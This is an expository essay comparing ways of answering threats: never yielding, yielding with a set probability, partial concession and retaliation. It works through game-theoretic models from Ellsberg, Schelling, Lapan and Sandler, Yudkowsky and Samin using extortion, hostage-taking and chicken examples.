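# Answering threats by yielding sometimes, yielding in part, or punishing the threatener, compared with never yielding

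## What a threat is and how a target can answer it

A threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply with a demand. Kidnappers, blackmailers, protection rackets and nuclear powers all make threats, and the target may be a person, a firm or a state. The simplest answers are to yield every time or to refuse every time. A target can also yield with a fixed probability, yield only part of what the threatener demands, or punish the threatener.

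Economists began studying threats in the 1950s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg did much of the early work. Both spent time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the US Air Force funded, and both focused mainly on how a threatener can get people to believe a threat. It is harder to settle which of the target's possible policies leads to the fewest carried-out threats when neither side is sure what the other is committed to.

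### Threats, offers, warnings and bluffs

"Threat" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off, and declaring it benefits them only because the target may comply. A declaration is therefore a threat if the speaker would not do the harmful act without the chance of influencing the target. A racketeer who says he will smash up a shop unless the owner pays him is making a threat, because he gains nothing from the damage itself. A bank that writes "pay your mortgage or we will repossess the house" is giving a warning, because the house is worth money to the bank and it would repossess even if the letter could not influence the borrower.

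The test has to cover everyone in the target's position, so the question is whether the act would still be worth doing if nobody changed their behaviour because of it. A kidnapper who has given up on a ransom may still kill the hostage so that the next family pays, and a test limited to the present family would class his demand as a warning. Some cases remain unclear. A state locks up thieves partly to keep them off the streets, which it would want anyway, and partly to deter others from stealing. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an undated essay on the conditions under which extortion works, offers a practical reason why people accept this kind of punishment but condemn extortion. Most people lose from living in a world with extortion, while the prospect of punishment can keep people cooperating.

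The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, describes a threat as a pledge to do harm and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits. A threat has to be carried out if it fails, and a promise if it succeeds. An employer whose offer of a bonus works has to pay the bonus. A racketeer whose victim pays has nothing more to do, which is why threatening people who always give in takes so little effort.

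It is not always obvious what counts as making someone worse off, though. The philosopher Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. According to *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before but is still only making a worse offer. The plain test mostly supports Frankfurt, because a merchant with other buyers would keep his goods from anyone who won't pay the new price, whether or not that changed the customer's mind. If he has no other buyer and turns down a price that would still leave him a profit, the refusal starts to look like a threat. Whether refusing an unfair offer is a threat is a question that belongs with retaliation.

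The law sorts these cases differently. For the legal scholar Berman, a threat is ordinarily extortion if the threatened act is itself impermissible, and bargaining if it is permissible. Blackmail is an exception because the threat is wrongful even though the act, such as publishing a true and embarrassing story, would be permissible on its own. The plain test treats blackmail and extortion alike, because neither the blackmailer nor the extortionist would bother with the act if it influenced nobody.

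A bluff is a threat that the threatener does not intend to carry out, or cannot. According to Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, in December 1958 an elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge of a New York bank teller's window and passed him a note saying that the glass held acid, that she would throw it in his face and that she had two men in the building. He gave her $3,420. The police arrested her when she tried a second robbery. Her glass held tap water, according to InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprint of a column by the economist Tim Harford. A quick-thinking teller might have refused, since the woman's best move would then have been to pick up the glass and try another bank. But the teller could not tell whether the liquid was acid, so he could not tell whether she was bluffing.

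### Ellsberg's game

Ellsberg opened a lecture on threats, given in Boston on 10 March 1959, with the robbery. In the printed text, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, which gives the victim a reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg listed four ways around this problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear to be irrational (or, like Hitler, actually be so).

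In Casselman's example, a victim who complies loses 20, and one who resists loses 100 if the threatener punishes and nothing otherwise. If the victim thinks resistance will bring punishment with probability *p*, resisting means losing 100*p* on average, so complying is better only when *p* is above 1/5. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk, and the threatener's task is to push the victim's estimate of *p* above it.

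The threshold depends on what the person deciding stands to lose. The money was not the teller's, so he lost almost nothing by complying, and even a very small chance of acid in the face was reason enough to pay. Banks later installed locks, alarms and other systems that their staff could not override, which took the decision away from the person with the least to lose by yielding.

Payoffs can also change, and the threshold changes with them. Ellsberg (1960) worked this out for nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. The critical risk there is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking and waiting. If American retaliatory forces were very vulnerable, he argued, that probability would be low, and even an ambiguous alarm could make a Soviet strike look rational. Submarines and hardened missiles would raise the critical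 risk. The target of a threat can similarly change the payoffs by making the harm hurt less or making surrender worse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions a target who publicly announces that she will never give in, so that she would lose her credibility as well as the money if she did.

### Five quantities and a running example

Five quantities describe most of what follows. *G* is the threatener's gain if the target yields. *K* is the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, and *e* is the probability that it does so if the target refuses. *C* is the target's loss from yielding, and *L* is the target's loss from an executed threat, meaning one that the threatener carries out after the target has not complied.

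*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a case in which Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 from him not to press it. The running example here is a racketeer who demands 10 from a shopkeeper. Smashing the shop would cost the racketeer 2, in trouble and risk of arrest, and the shopkeeper 50.

| Quantity | Alice and Bob | Racketeer and shopkeeper |
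|---|---|---|
| *G*, threatener's gain if the target yields | $1,000 | 10 |
| *K*, threatener's cost of carrying out the threat | $500 | 2 |
| *e*, probability of carrying it out after a refusal | unknown to Bob | unknown to the shopkeeper |
| *C*, target's loss from yielding | $1,000 | 10 |
| *L*, target's loss from an executed threat | $10,000 | 50 |
| *C*/*L*, the critical risk | 1/10 | 1/5 |

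If the shopkeeper is sure to pay, the racketeer makes 10 just by making the threat. If the shopkeeper is sure to refuse, the racketeer can walk away with nothing or smash the shop and be 2 worse off. *G* and *C* are equal here because the payment is in money, but they need not be. A ransom of released prisoners, for example, may be worth far more to one side than it costs the other.

Taken by itself, the shopkeeper's decision is Ellsberg's. Refusing costs 50*e* on average and paying costs 10, so paying is better whenever *e* is above 1/5. That calculation starts from a racketeer already standing in the shop, and it leaves out why he came. People who hear that the shopkeeper paid may come too. The real cost of meeting a demand for $10,000 may therefore be well above $10,000, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out. One could fold those later demands into *C*, but it is cleaner to let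 *C* cover only what the target gives up this time, and to count the later demands by comparing policies, meaning rules that the target follows across all the threats it may meet. These are the policies to compare:

- Strict refusal means never yielding to any threat, whatever the cost in the case at hand.
- Always yielding means meeting every demand, and few people defend it, but the other policies need it as a point of comparison.
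- Probabilistic concession means yielding to the whole demand with a probability fixed in advance, which the target keeps at or below a concession ceiling, the highest probability at which threatening still does not pay.
- Partial concession means giving up part of the demand, for instance as much as the threatener would get as its fair share in a bargain where neither side exploits the other.
- Retaliation means imposing a cost on the threatener, at some cost to oneself, because of the threat or its execution, and a target can combine it with any of the other policies.

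### What each side does not know

How well these policies work depends on the kind of threatener. A responsive threatener makes a threat only if he expects to gain from it, given the target's policy. A responsive racketeer, for example, does not threaten a shopkeeper who he knows will refuse. A committed threatener makes the threat whatever the target's policy and carries it out if the target refuses, so for him *e* is 1. The target usually cannot tell which kind it is facing. A responsive threatener who has misjudged his target may also carry out the threat, because doing so makes his next one more believable.

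Slantchev uses a small model to show why a state can gain by committing itself. Two states in a crisis can each escalate or hold back. If one escalates alone, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both escalate, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. When neither state can bind itself, in the symmetric equilibrium each escalates one time in five and loses 0.2 on average. If one state instead moves first and destroys its own means of backing down, the other must either hold back and lose 1 or escalate and lose 5. It holds back, and the committed state gains 1.

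A target can also bind itself. If a shopkeeper has visibly made it impossible to pay, a responsive racketeer will go elsewhere. The threatener also does not know whether the target will hold to its policy once the threat is real, because shopkeepers who would pay have every reason to say that they won't. If both sides bind themselves before either learns about the other, the racketeer smashes the shop and both lose. Much the same happens when one side's commitment is real but the other takes it for a bluff.

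It is unclear whether the threatener or the target would gain if each could predict the other better. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds it as plausible that, with perfect prediction, the threatener would commit to the threat and the target would foresee this and pay as that the threatener would foresee a refusal and make no threat. The essay also reports an argument that the worse predictor may come out ahead, because the better predictor can see and verify the other's commitments and then has to work around them. The essay leaves the question open, which seems right as far as the logic of the two-person game goes. Any advantage for the target has to come from something else, such as the number of targets who refuse together or the share of threateners who are responsive.

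### Two yardsticks

The policies should be compared by the target's total loss, including what it gives up by yielding, as well as by how many threats are executed. If only executed threats counted, always yielding would win. Imagine a town with a hundred shops and a different racketeer considering a threat against each one. Ten of the racketeers are committed, ninety are responsive, and all of them know what the shopkeepers will do. If every shopkeeper always yields, all hundred racketeers turn up, nobody smashes anything, and the shopkeepers lose 1,000 between them. If every shopkeeper always refuses, the ninety responsive racketeers stay away and the ten committed ones smash ten shops, for a loss of 500. Always yielding prevents those ten attacks but doubles the town's loss.

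Strict refusal does not always produce the smaller total loss. With thirty committed racketeers, the town would lose 1,500 by refusing. The two policies lose the same amount when twenty in a hundred are committed, which matches the critical risk of 1/5 because both calculations balance a loss of 10 against a chance of losing 50. The example also favors strict refusal by assuming that every responsive racketeer knows the policy and believes it.

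Always yielding may not keep the count at zero either. If several threateners go after the same target at once, each with a bigger threat than the last, their demands can add up to more than the target has. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a threat auction, but suggests that it would probably not work well for the threateners, since a target facing many of them has more reason to refuse them all.

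The number of executed threats still matters alongside the total loss. When the shopkeeper pays, 10 goes to the racketeer, but when the racketeer smashes the shop, 52 is lost to everyone. The person who chooses the policy is also often not the one who suffers when it fails. A government that refuses to pay a ransom keeps its money, while the hostage bears most of *L* if the threat is carried out.

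## The case for never yielding

The argument for never yielding starts with the responsive racketeer, who leaves a shopkeeper alone if he knows she will refuse. She then never has to choose between losing 10 and losing 50.

Defenders of never yielding can admit that once a racketeer has made a threat he will carry out, the shopkeeper does better to pay. But they argue that a shopkeeper known to reason this way will be threatened much more often.

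The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about bargains in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two players meet for four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each can cooperate or defect. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player then offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, provided the other cooperates in all four. The second player gets 9 if she accepts and 8 if she refuses. Yudkowsky thinks she should refuse anyway. The players can read each other's source code, so anyone who saw that she would accept 9 would offer her only that, and she would never get 12.

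Yudkowsky also gives a tentative definition of a player whom nobody can exploit. Such a player ends up below the fair result only if the opponent does too. If bargaining fails, the player ends up below what both would get without a deal only if the opponent does too. Yudkowsky notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail. If the shopkeeper pays, she ends up at −10 and the racketeer at +10, which the definition forbids. If she refuses and he smashes the shop, they end up at −50 and −2, which it allows. She then loses 40 more than if she had paid, so refusing makes sense only if it keeps most racketeers away.

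One commenter on the essay, who says he stubbornly rejects most blackmail, makes an exception where the victim loses nothing by complying and the blackmailer loses next to nothing by the blackmail. The exception is reasonable, because refusing is worthwhile for saving the target *C* and for making the threatener lose *K* if he goes ahead, and here both are close to zero.

Governments make the same argument about terrorists, along with others. Neumann (2007), in *Negotiating With Terrorists*, summarises the usual case against negotiating, which is that democracies must never reward violence, and that talks give terrorists legitimacy, undermine people who have sought change peacefully and set a dangerous precedent. But he notes that the British government kept a secret back channel to the Irish Republican Army even after the group's 1991 mortar attack on Downing Street nearly killed the whole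 cabinet.

Much of that case is about talking, which strict refusal permits. A government can talk to kidnappers for weeks, find out whether they are bluffing and still give them nothing. Economists who write about hostage-taking often don't distinguish talking from yielding, and in the models below "negotiating" means giving the hostage-takers something they demanded.

### What the argument needs

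Never yielding deters threats only if threateners know the policy and believe it. A racketeer who would gain 10 from a payment and lose 2 by smashing the shop after a refusal expects to come out ahead on average if he thinks the chance of payment is above one in six, since 10 × 1/6 equals 2 × 5/6. For a bluffer, who wouldn't smash the shop, any chance of payment is enough.

Mistakes of this kind can quickly cancel the savings from refusing. In the town of a hundred shops from the previous section, ten racketeers were committed, and strict refusal cost the shopkeepers 500, against 1,000 for always yielding. Suppose ten of the ninety responsive racketeers haven't heard about the policy, or don't believe it, and smash the shops that refuse them so that people will take their next threats seriously. The town now loses twenty shops, or 1,000, the same as if the shopkeepers had always yielded.

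The target also has to keep to the policy when the harm is imminent. Strict refusal benefits the target by deterring threats, but by the time the shopkeeper has to act on it, it has failed to deter this one. Losing 50 then gets her only some protection against later threats.

The threatener has to lose something by carrying out the threat. By definition, this loss, *K*, is above zero, but it may be small. If a racketeer lost almost nothing by smashing a shop, he would also lose almost nothing when an owner refused, and he could try every shop in the street in the hope that one owner would give in. Kidnapping is easier to discourage in this respect, because the kidnapper has to take risks to seize a hostage before he can demand anything.

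Finally, the threatener must want only compliance. A group that takes hostages partly to get on television gets some of what it wants even if the government refuses its demand. By the plain test that demand is only partly a threat, since the group might take hostages with no hope of a concession. A racketeer can be in a similar position if other shopkeepers are still paying. Smashing the shop of one owner who refuses may frighten ten others into paying promptly, and then the attack is not a loss for the racketeer.

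### Lapan and Sandler's model

The economists Lapan and Sandler asked in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (1988) when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating with hostage-takers. Sandler and Arce described the earlier paper's game and its results in *Terrorism & game theory* (2003).

In the game, the government first decides how much to spend on deterrence, such as guards or metal detectors. More spending makes an attempt to seize hostages more likely to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, based on how likely they think it is that the attempt will fail and that the government will give in. If they seize hostages, the government either concedes or refuses, in which case the hostages remain captive.

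The terrorists attack if they expect to gain from it. Let *f* be the chance that the attempt fails and *J* what they lose if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the government concedes, *G* what they gain if it does, and *N* what they get if it refuses. They attack when

(1 − *f*) × [*qG* + (1 − *q*)*N*] − *fJ* > 0.

Suppose a concession is worth 10 to hostage-takers, a refusal costs them 2 and a failed attempt costs them 6. With no guards, they attack if they think the government will concede more than one time in six, the same threshold as the racketeer's. If guards stop half of all attempts, the threshold rises to two in three. A government with good security can therefore deter attacks with a less convincing promise not to concede. Harichandan (2022), in *Counter-Terrorism Efforts by Government in case of hostage taking*, reports both effects from the 1988 paper, with attacks becoming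 more likely as the chance of seizing hostages or of winning a concession rises.

If everyone is certain that the government will refuse, *q* is zero and the terrorists' expected payoff is (1 − *f*)*N* − *fJ*. This is negative whenever *N* is negative, however much the government spends on guards. That is the usual argument for strict refusal, and it is correct within the model.

The argument fails when *N* is positive. If news coverage of the hostage-taking is worth 5 to the group, a refusal leaves it 3 ahead instead of 2 behind. Even a completely believable promise never to yield then no longer deters the group, and the government has to stop at least a third of attempts to make attacking a loss. Some groups may gain even from a failed attempt, because they regard their dead as martyrs. *J* is then negative, and no combination of guards and refusals makes the attack unattractive. Sandler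 and Arce call such groups fanatical.

According to Sandler and Arce, Lapan and Sandler showed that the effectiveness of a no-negotiation promise depends on four conditions. The promise must be credible, both sides must have complete information, the terrorists must gain only from a concession, and the government must spend enough to prevent attackers from seizing hostages. Sandler and Arce consider each condition doubtful in practice. The spending condition seems unnecessary if the other three hold exactly, since the terrorists would then not attack even unguarded targets. Spending matters because the other three never hold exactly. In *Calculating Terror*, a master's thesis on hostage-taking, Laster (2013) lists much the same conditions and points out that attacks continue against countries that have made the promise and spend heavily on security.

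### Why a government breaks its promise

When a government promises never to yield, it doesn't yet know who the hostages will be. Suppose it puts the harm from yielding at 20 units, including the later kidnappings that yielding would encourage, and the harm from losing a typical hostage at 10. Refusing is the better choice, and the government can promise it sincerely. Then a group seizes a school, and the harm from refusing is 60. The promise has already failed to prevent this attack, and keeping it would now do 40 units more harm than breaking it.

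Economists call a plan time inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to follow when the time comes. In Sandler and Arce's explanation of the 1988 result, the promise never to negotiate is time inconsistent if terrorists capture sufficiently valuable hostages. Some of the policy's firmest supporters have bargained for hostages or been prepared to. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren terrorists seized at Maalot in May 1974. During the Irangate affair of 1985–1986, the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen.

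If a government will refuse to yield for one kidnapped traveller but will yield for a classroom, terrorists can work this out, and a group that wants a concession has a reason to take a classroom hostage. The promise never to yield may then discourage the less serious kidnappings and leave the worst ones as attractive as before.

One remedy is to take the decision away from the people who will be tempted to yield. Sandler and Arce mention a constitutional amendment, or a heavy penalty for breaking the policy. The bank locks that staff cannot override work the same way. The serious risk is that a group seizes a school anyway, because it doubts the law or wants the publicity, and the government can no longer save the children by giving in.

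Reputation is the other remedy. A government that expects many more kidnappings has to consider what future kidnappers will learn from a concession now. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013. Lapan and Sandler included reputation costs in a multi-period version of their model. Laster takes their results to suggest that maintaining a reputation for never conceding might be the best policy in that version, but says a detailed analysis is missing.

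Reputation matters more to a decision-maker who looks further ahead. If a minister who expects to lose office within weeks yields, she gets credit for bringing the hostages home, and her successor has to deal with the next kidnappings. Harichandan assumes the opposite in her model, where a politically unstable government never negotiates because it would gain nothing. That seems doubtful, since such a government also has the least to lose from encouraging future kidnappers.

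### What refusal leaves behind

Never yielding does not protect a target from a committed threatener, even if the target always keeps its promise to refuse and everyone believes it. Such a threatener does not adjust to the target's policy, so he carries out his threat every time the target refuses.

Threateners can have good reasons to commit to carrying out their threats. Harichandan summarises an account by the economist Peter Leeson of pirates who slaughtered crews that resisted and spared crews that surrendered. Because the pirates lost men and damaged their ships when they fought, they wanted a reputation for doing exactly what they threatened, so that the next crew would give up without a fight. In the game that models this, where each side knows everything about the other, the crew surrenders and the pirates spare them. Under a policy of never yielding, the crew would resist, which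 would work only if enough crews did so to make piracy unprofitable, or if the pirates found out about the policy before they settled on their own. It is disputed whether threateners or targets get to commit first.

Not every executed threat counts against never yielding. Laster distinguishes a kidnapper, who takes hostages only if he expects the government to pay, from a killer, who always takes hostages and kills them even after he is paid. Refusing to pay the killer causes no extra deaths, and in her model even a weak government would refuse him if it could recognise him. Strict refusal does the most damage when the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat but will keep his word if the target complies, because payment would have prevented the harm and refusal did not prevent the threat.

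The target usually can't tell these people apart, so it can't yield only to the last kind. A policy of yielding to anyone who seems committed gives everyone else a reason to seem committed. Lapan and Sandler studied a similar problem in a 1993 paper, which Sandler and Arce also describe. A terrorist group knows how strong it is, while the government has to guess from the scale of the group's early attacks. A weak group can spend most of its resources at the start to look strong, but it will have little left if the government is not fooled.

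In this model, the government can either never surrender or surrender only to groups whose early attacks pass a certain threshold. It prefers the second policy, even though it will sometimes surrender to a weak group and regret it, because doing so can limit its expected losses from attacks. The threshold works only because large attacks use up resources that a weak group cannot spare. A racketeer can claim to be committed without using up any resources, so if a shopkeeper paid everyone who made that claim, all hundred racketeers would soon make it. To do better than strict refusal, she needs a way to give in to some of the ten committed racketeers without giving the other ninety a reason to come.

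## Yielding with a set probability

The shopkeeper can give in to some of the committed racketeers by leaving the choice to chance. If she rolls a die after every demand and pays only on a six, nobody gains by looking more determined, because she treats everyone alike. Some committed racketeers then take her money and leave her shop standing. The hard part is finding a probability low enough that the responsive racketeers still stay away.

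In *Planecrash*, a web novel he co-wrote, Yudkowsky described a rule of this kind for responding to unfair offers. In 2024 Mikhail Samin, who works on AI safety, extended the rule to threats.

### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts anything above zero will get $1 from a proposer who knows this. A responder who rejects everything below $5 will get $5 from a proposer who knows this, but nothing from one who honestly thinks $4 is fair or who has committed to offering $4 whatever she does.

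In the novel, older pupils teach the method to schoolchildren who are dividing twelve sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using the method at work, applies it to splitting $10. Suppose the responder thinks an equal split is fair and the proposer wants to keep $6. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than 6 × 5/6, or $5, so he would do better by offering an equal split. If he wants to keep $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, and he still averages less than $5.

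The rule also lets the probability drop a little further below the break-even point as the offer gets worse, so that greedier proposers do worse on average. The third column below shows one possible set of probabilities.

| Proposer keeps | Break-even probability | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | – | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | 82% | $4.92 | $3.28 |
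| $7 | 71% | 69% | $4.83 | $2.07 |
| $8 | 63% | 59% | $4.72 | $1.18 |
| $9 | 56% | 51% | $4.59 | $0.51 |

The responder could push the proposer's average much lower by rejecting more often, but that would cost her money too. Yudkowsky keeps that average close to $5 because the unfair offer may be an honest mistake. If two people each believe they deserve $6, the proposer offers $4, and the responder, who thinks the proposer deserves only $4, accepts with a probability just under 4/6. They still make a deal about two times in three, whereas they would never make one if both always rejected what they thought unfair.

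A simpler rule is to accept an offer of *x* dollars with probability *x*/10. This also makes 5:5 the proposer's best offer, because he averages $2.50 from it and $2.40 from offering $4. But it wastes far more money, because the responder accepts $4 only 40% of the time, against 83% under Yudkowsky's rule, and $1 only 10% of the time, against 56%. Taken literally, the simpler rule also has her reject half of all equal splits.

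A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* asks why the responder should be satisfied with half. She could, for example, accept with a probability equal to the square of her share. The proposer would then do best to offer her two-thirds, which she would accept four times in nine. She would average $2.96, so this rule hurts her. A better rule would be to always accept $8 and to accept lower offers rarely enough that the proposer averages less than $2 from them. A proposer who cares only about average payoff would then offer her $8.

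He can defend himself with the same rule. He offers her the $8 with a probability just under 5/8 and otherwise offers nothing, so she averages less than the $5 she would have got by being reasonable. Both players therefore need an idea of what is fair before they can work out the probabilities. The next section discusses where that idea could come from.

The rule grew out of Yudkowsky's 2013 essay, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In its example of a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Yudkowsky argued that a player should reject a deal that gave her 9 and her opponent 14, even though each would get only 8 without a deal. But she could accept a deal that gave her 10 and her opponent 11, because the opponent would also get less than the fair 12 and would gain nothing from a skewed idea of fairness.

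The essay did not mention randomising, so this only worked if the players could find a deal that was somewhat bad for both of them. Randomising turns any unfair deal into one like that. If the player accepts the 9:14 deal with a probability just under 2/3, her opponent averages just under 12 and she averages about 8.67, which is more than the 8 she gets by refusing.

### The game of chicken

Samin's main example of a threat is a version of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, he gets −1 and the other gets 5. If neither swerves, they crash and both get −100. Samin takes the fair result to be 2 each, which is what the drivers average if they toss a coin to decide who swerves.

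Suppose one driver commits to going straight. If the other swerves with probability *q*, the committed driver averages 5*q* − 100(1 − *q*). This is less than the coin toss average of 2 as long as *q* is below 102/105, or about 97%. So even if the other driver swerves 97 times in 100, committing is slightly worse than agreeing to the toss.

A driver who never gives way crashes every time she meets a committed opponent, for an average of −100. Under Samin's rule she crashes with such opponents about 3% of the time and averages about −4. Always swerving would give her −1 against them, but everyone else would then refuse to swerve for her. If uncommitted opponents know she follows Samin's rule and settle for the coin toss, the rule serves her better than always swerving unless more than half of all drivers are committed.

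The same calculation covers every case so far. Let *H* be what the person making the demand gets if the target yields, *N* what he gets if the target refuses, and *F* what he would get from a fair deal. Making the demand doesn't pay as long as *qH* + (1 − *q*)*N* is below *F*, which means that *q* has to stay below

(*F* − *N*) / (*H* − *N*).

This is the concession ceiling.

| Case | *H* | *F* | *N* | Ceiling |
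|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer wants $6 of $10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Proposer wants $9 of $10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 5/9 |
| Four-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 14 | 12 | 8 | 2/3 |
| Chicken | 5 | 2 | −100 | 102/105 |

Samin applies the rule to committed threateners too, and calls them stones. The target risks a crash with a stone, even though refusing won't change what the stone does, because always swerving would give people a reason to turn themselves into stones. It would also give them a reason to send someone with no authority to negotiate, as when a racketeer sends a boy to collect the money. The target therefore responds to the demand itself and ignores how it came about.

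The exception is a harm that nobody arranged in order to influence the target. A driver should simply swerve for a boulder that has rolled down a hill, because boulders don't roll more often if drivers avoid them. The choice is harder when she can't tell a real boulder from an imitation. Threateners might also make themselves as unresponsive as boulders before targets adopt any rule, an objection that belongs with the question of whether threateners adapt at all.

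### Pure extortion

Chicken gives a high ceiling mainly because a crash is terrible for the threatener too. A racketeer is in a different position. He deserves nothing from the shopkeeper, so *F* is zero, and he loses little by smashing her shop. The ceiling for extortion is worked out here from the quantities in the first section, and is not taken from Samin or Yudkowsky. *H* is the gain *G* from a payment, and *N* is −*eK*, the cost of carrying out the threat multiplied by the chance that he does so. The racketeer gains nothing on average as long as

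*q* < *eK* / (*G* + *eK*).

In the running example, *G* is 10 and *K* is 2. For a racketeer who is sure to carry out his threat, the ceiling is 2/12, or 1/6, the same threshold as in the previous section. If *K* were 90, perhaps because he would certainly go to prison for smashing the shop, the ceiling would be 90%.

| Cost to the racketeer of smashing the shop | Always carries it out | Half the time | One time in ten |
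|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90 | 90% | 82% | 47% |

The ceiling on the probability of yielding also depends on the size of the demand. If a racketeer would lose 2 by smashing the shop, the ceiling is 2/42, or about 5%, when he demands 40, and 2/3 when he demands 1. The target can therefore meet small demands fairly often but should nearly always refuse large ones.

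How much the shopkeeper gains from the rule depends on the ceiling. If she always refuses a committed racketeer, she loses her shop, a loss of 50. If she pays one time in six, she loses 10 on those occasions and the shop the other five times, for an average loss of about 43. With a ceiling of 90%, her average loss would drop to 14. The ceiling is close to zero when the threatener loses almost nothing by carrying out the threat, like a blackmailer who only has to post a letter, and the rule is then almost the same as never yielding.

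Bluffers are a worse problem, because any chance of payment attracts them and strict refusal would keep them all away. If the shopkeeper pays one demand in six, she loses 10/6 on average to each bluffer and saves 40/6 on each committed racketeer, so four bluffers for every committed racketeer cancel the benefit. Changing the probability doesn't help, because it changes the loss and the saving in the same proportion.

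This problem is smaller if the threatener loses something just by making the threat. If the time and risk of each visit to a shop amount to a loss of 1 for the racketeer, a bluffer stays away as long as the shopkeeper pays less than one time in ten, and a committed racketeer profits only if she pays more than one time in four. Kidnappers lose much more in time and risk by making their threat. In Lapan and Sandler's game, a well-guarded government can concede up to two times in three without making an attack worthwhile, provided the hostage-takers want only a concession.

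### When the threatener randomises

The threatener can also use chance, an idea economists described long before anyone proposed it for targets. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a "fractional threat", in which the threatener commits to punishing a refusal with some probability less than one. An excessive threat harms the threatener only if it fails, but it may fail because the threatener has misjudged the target, or because the target did not hear it or cannot comply.

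Schelling advises threatening punishment with the lowest probability that still makes compliance the better choice. In his model, this is just above 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is what the target loses if punished divided by what it gains by defying the threat unpunished, both measured against complying. For the shopkeeper, getting away with a refusal is 10 better than paying and losing the shop is 40 worse, so *X* is 4 and the threshold is 1/5. This threshold is the same as Ellsberg's critical risk, viewed from the racketeer's side.

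Suppose one shopkeeper in ten will refuse whatever happens, and smashing a shop costs the racketeer 90. If he always carries out his threat, he gains 10 from each of nine shopkeepers and loses 90 on the tenth, so he breaks even. If he carries it out just over one time in five, he averages a little less than 7.2 per shop. Schelling makes the general point that threatening to act with some probability can be worthwhile when threatening to act for certain is not.

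Lowering *e* from 1 to 1/5 reduces the concession ceiling from 90% to about 64% when *K* is 90, and from 17% to about 4% when *K* is 2. But it also reduces the shopkeeper's average loss from refusing. At the critical risk, that loss is no greater than the loss from paying, so she gains nothing from yielding sometimes and might as well refuse every time. Yielding with a set probability is useful only when the risk that the threat will be carried out is above that critical level.

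Schelling discusses a second kind of threat, which he says leaves something to chance because the threatener doesn't fully control whether it is carried out. In his example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver is answering one threat with another, and he doesn't need to convince the hitchhiker that he would crash deliberately, because the car may crash whether he wants it to or not.

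Schelling thought that in a limited war, neither side would choose all-out nuclear war, but each battle makes it a little more likely through accident or panic. If a state threatens a one-in-twenty risk of all-out war and has to carry out the threat, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war. The hitchhiker's driver and the state both raise the danger until the other side backs down. A target using Samin's rule instead wants its probability of yielding to stay fixed however much pressure the threatener applies.

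### How close to the ceiling

A shopkeeper who pays when a die lands on six pays with probability 1/6, which is exactly the ceiling and slightly too high. The racketeer then averages zero whether he comes or stays at home, so he has no reason to stay away. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 essay worried about opponents who, when two choices are equally good for them, pick the one that is worse for the other player. The commenter called them pirates, after a puzzle in game theory, and suggested making sure that they always lose a little by behaving badly.

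*Pure or Unstable* (2026) shows that this problem is general. It studies Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and chooses a reply. For almost all payoffs, it proves, the best commitment either involves no randomising or is unstable, meaning that the second player has an equally good reply that leaves the first worse off. It recommends that players who would need to randomise choose a commitment that still works if the other player breaks ties against them. For the shopkeeper, this means paying with a probability below one in six.

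How much less depends on how accurately threateners judge her. If she pays 15% of the time and a racketeer thinks it is 18%, he will threaten her. If she never pays, he has to overestimate by 17 percentage points to make the same mistake. So raising the probability that she pays helps her against committed racketeers but leaves less room for error with responsive ones. The effect is greater with *K* at 90, because moving from never paying to paying 88% of the time uses up nearly all of a very wide margin. Another commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* similarly complains that a chance of acceptance gives an overoptimistic opponent an excuse to try his luck, while a flat refusal would not.

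The shopkeeper may also know little about the racketeer's payoffs. Samin advises her to refuse if she knows nothing about them, and otherwise to yield only with a probability that she is certain won't make the threat worthwhile. Suppose she thinks that a payment is worth between 10 and 30 to the racketeer and that smashing the shop would cost him between 2 and 90. To be safe, she should assume that he gains 30 and loses 2, and so yield less than about 6% of the time. If she also can't rule out a bluff, she should never yield. Samin's advice therefore mostly amounts to always refusing when the threatener is a stranger.

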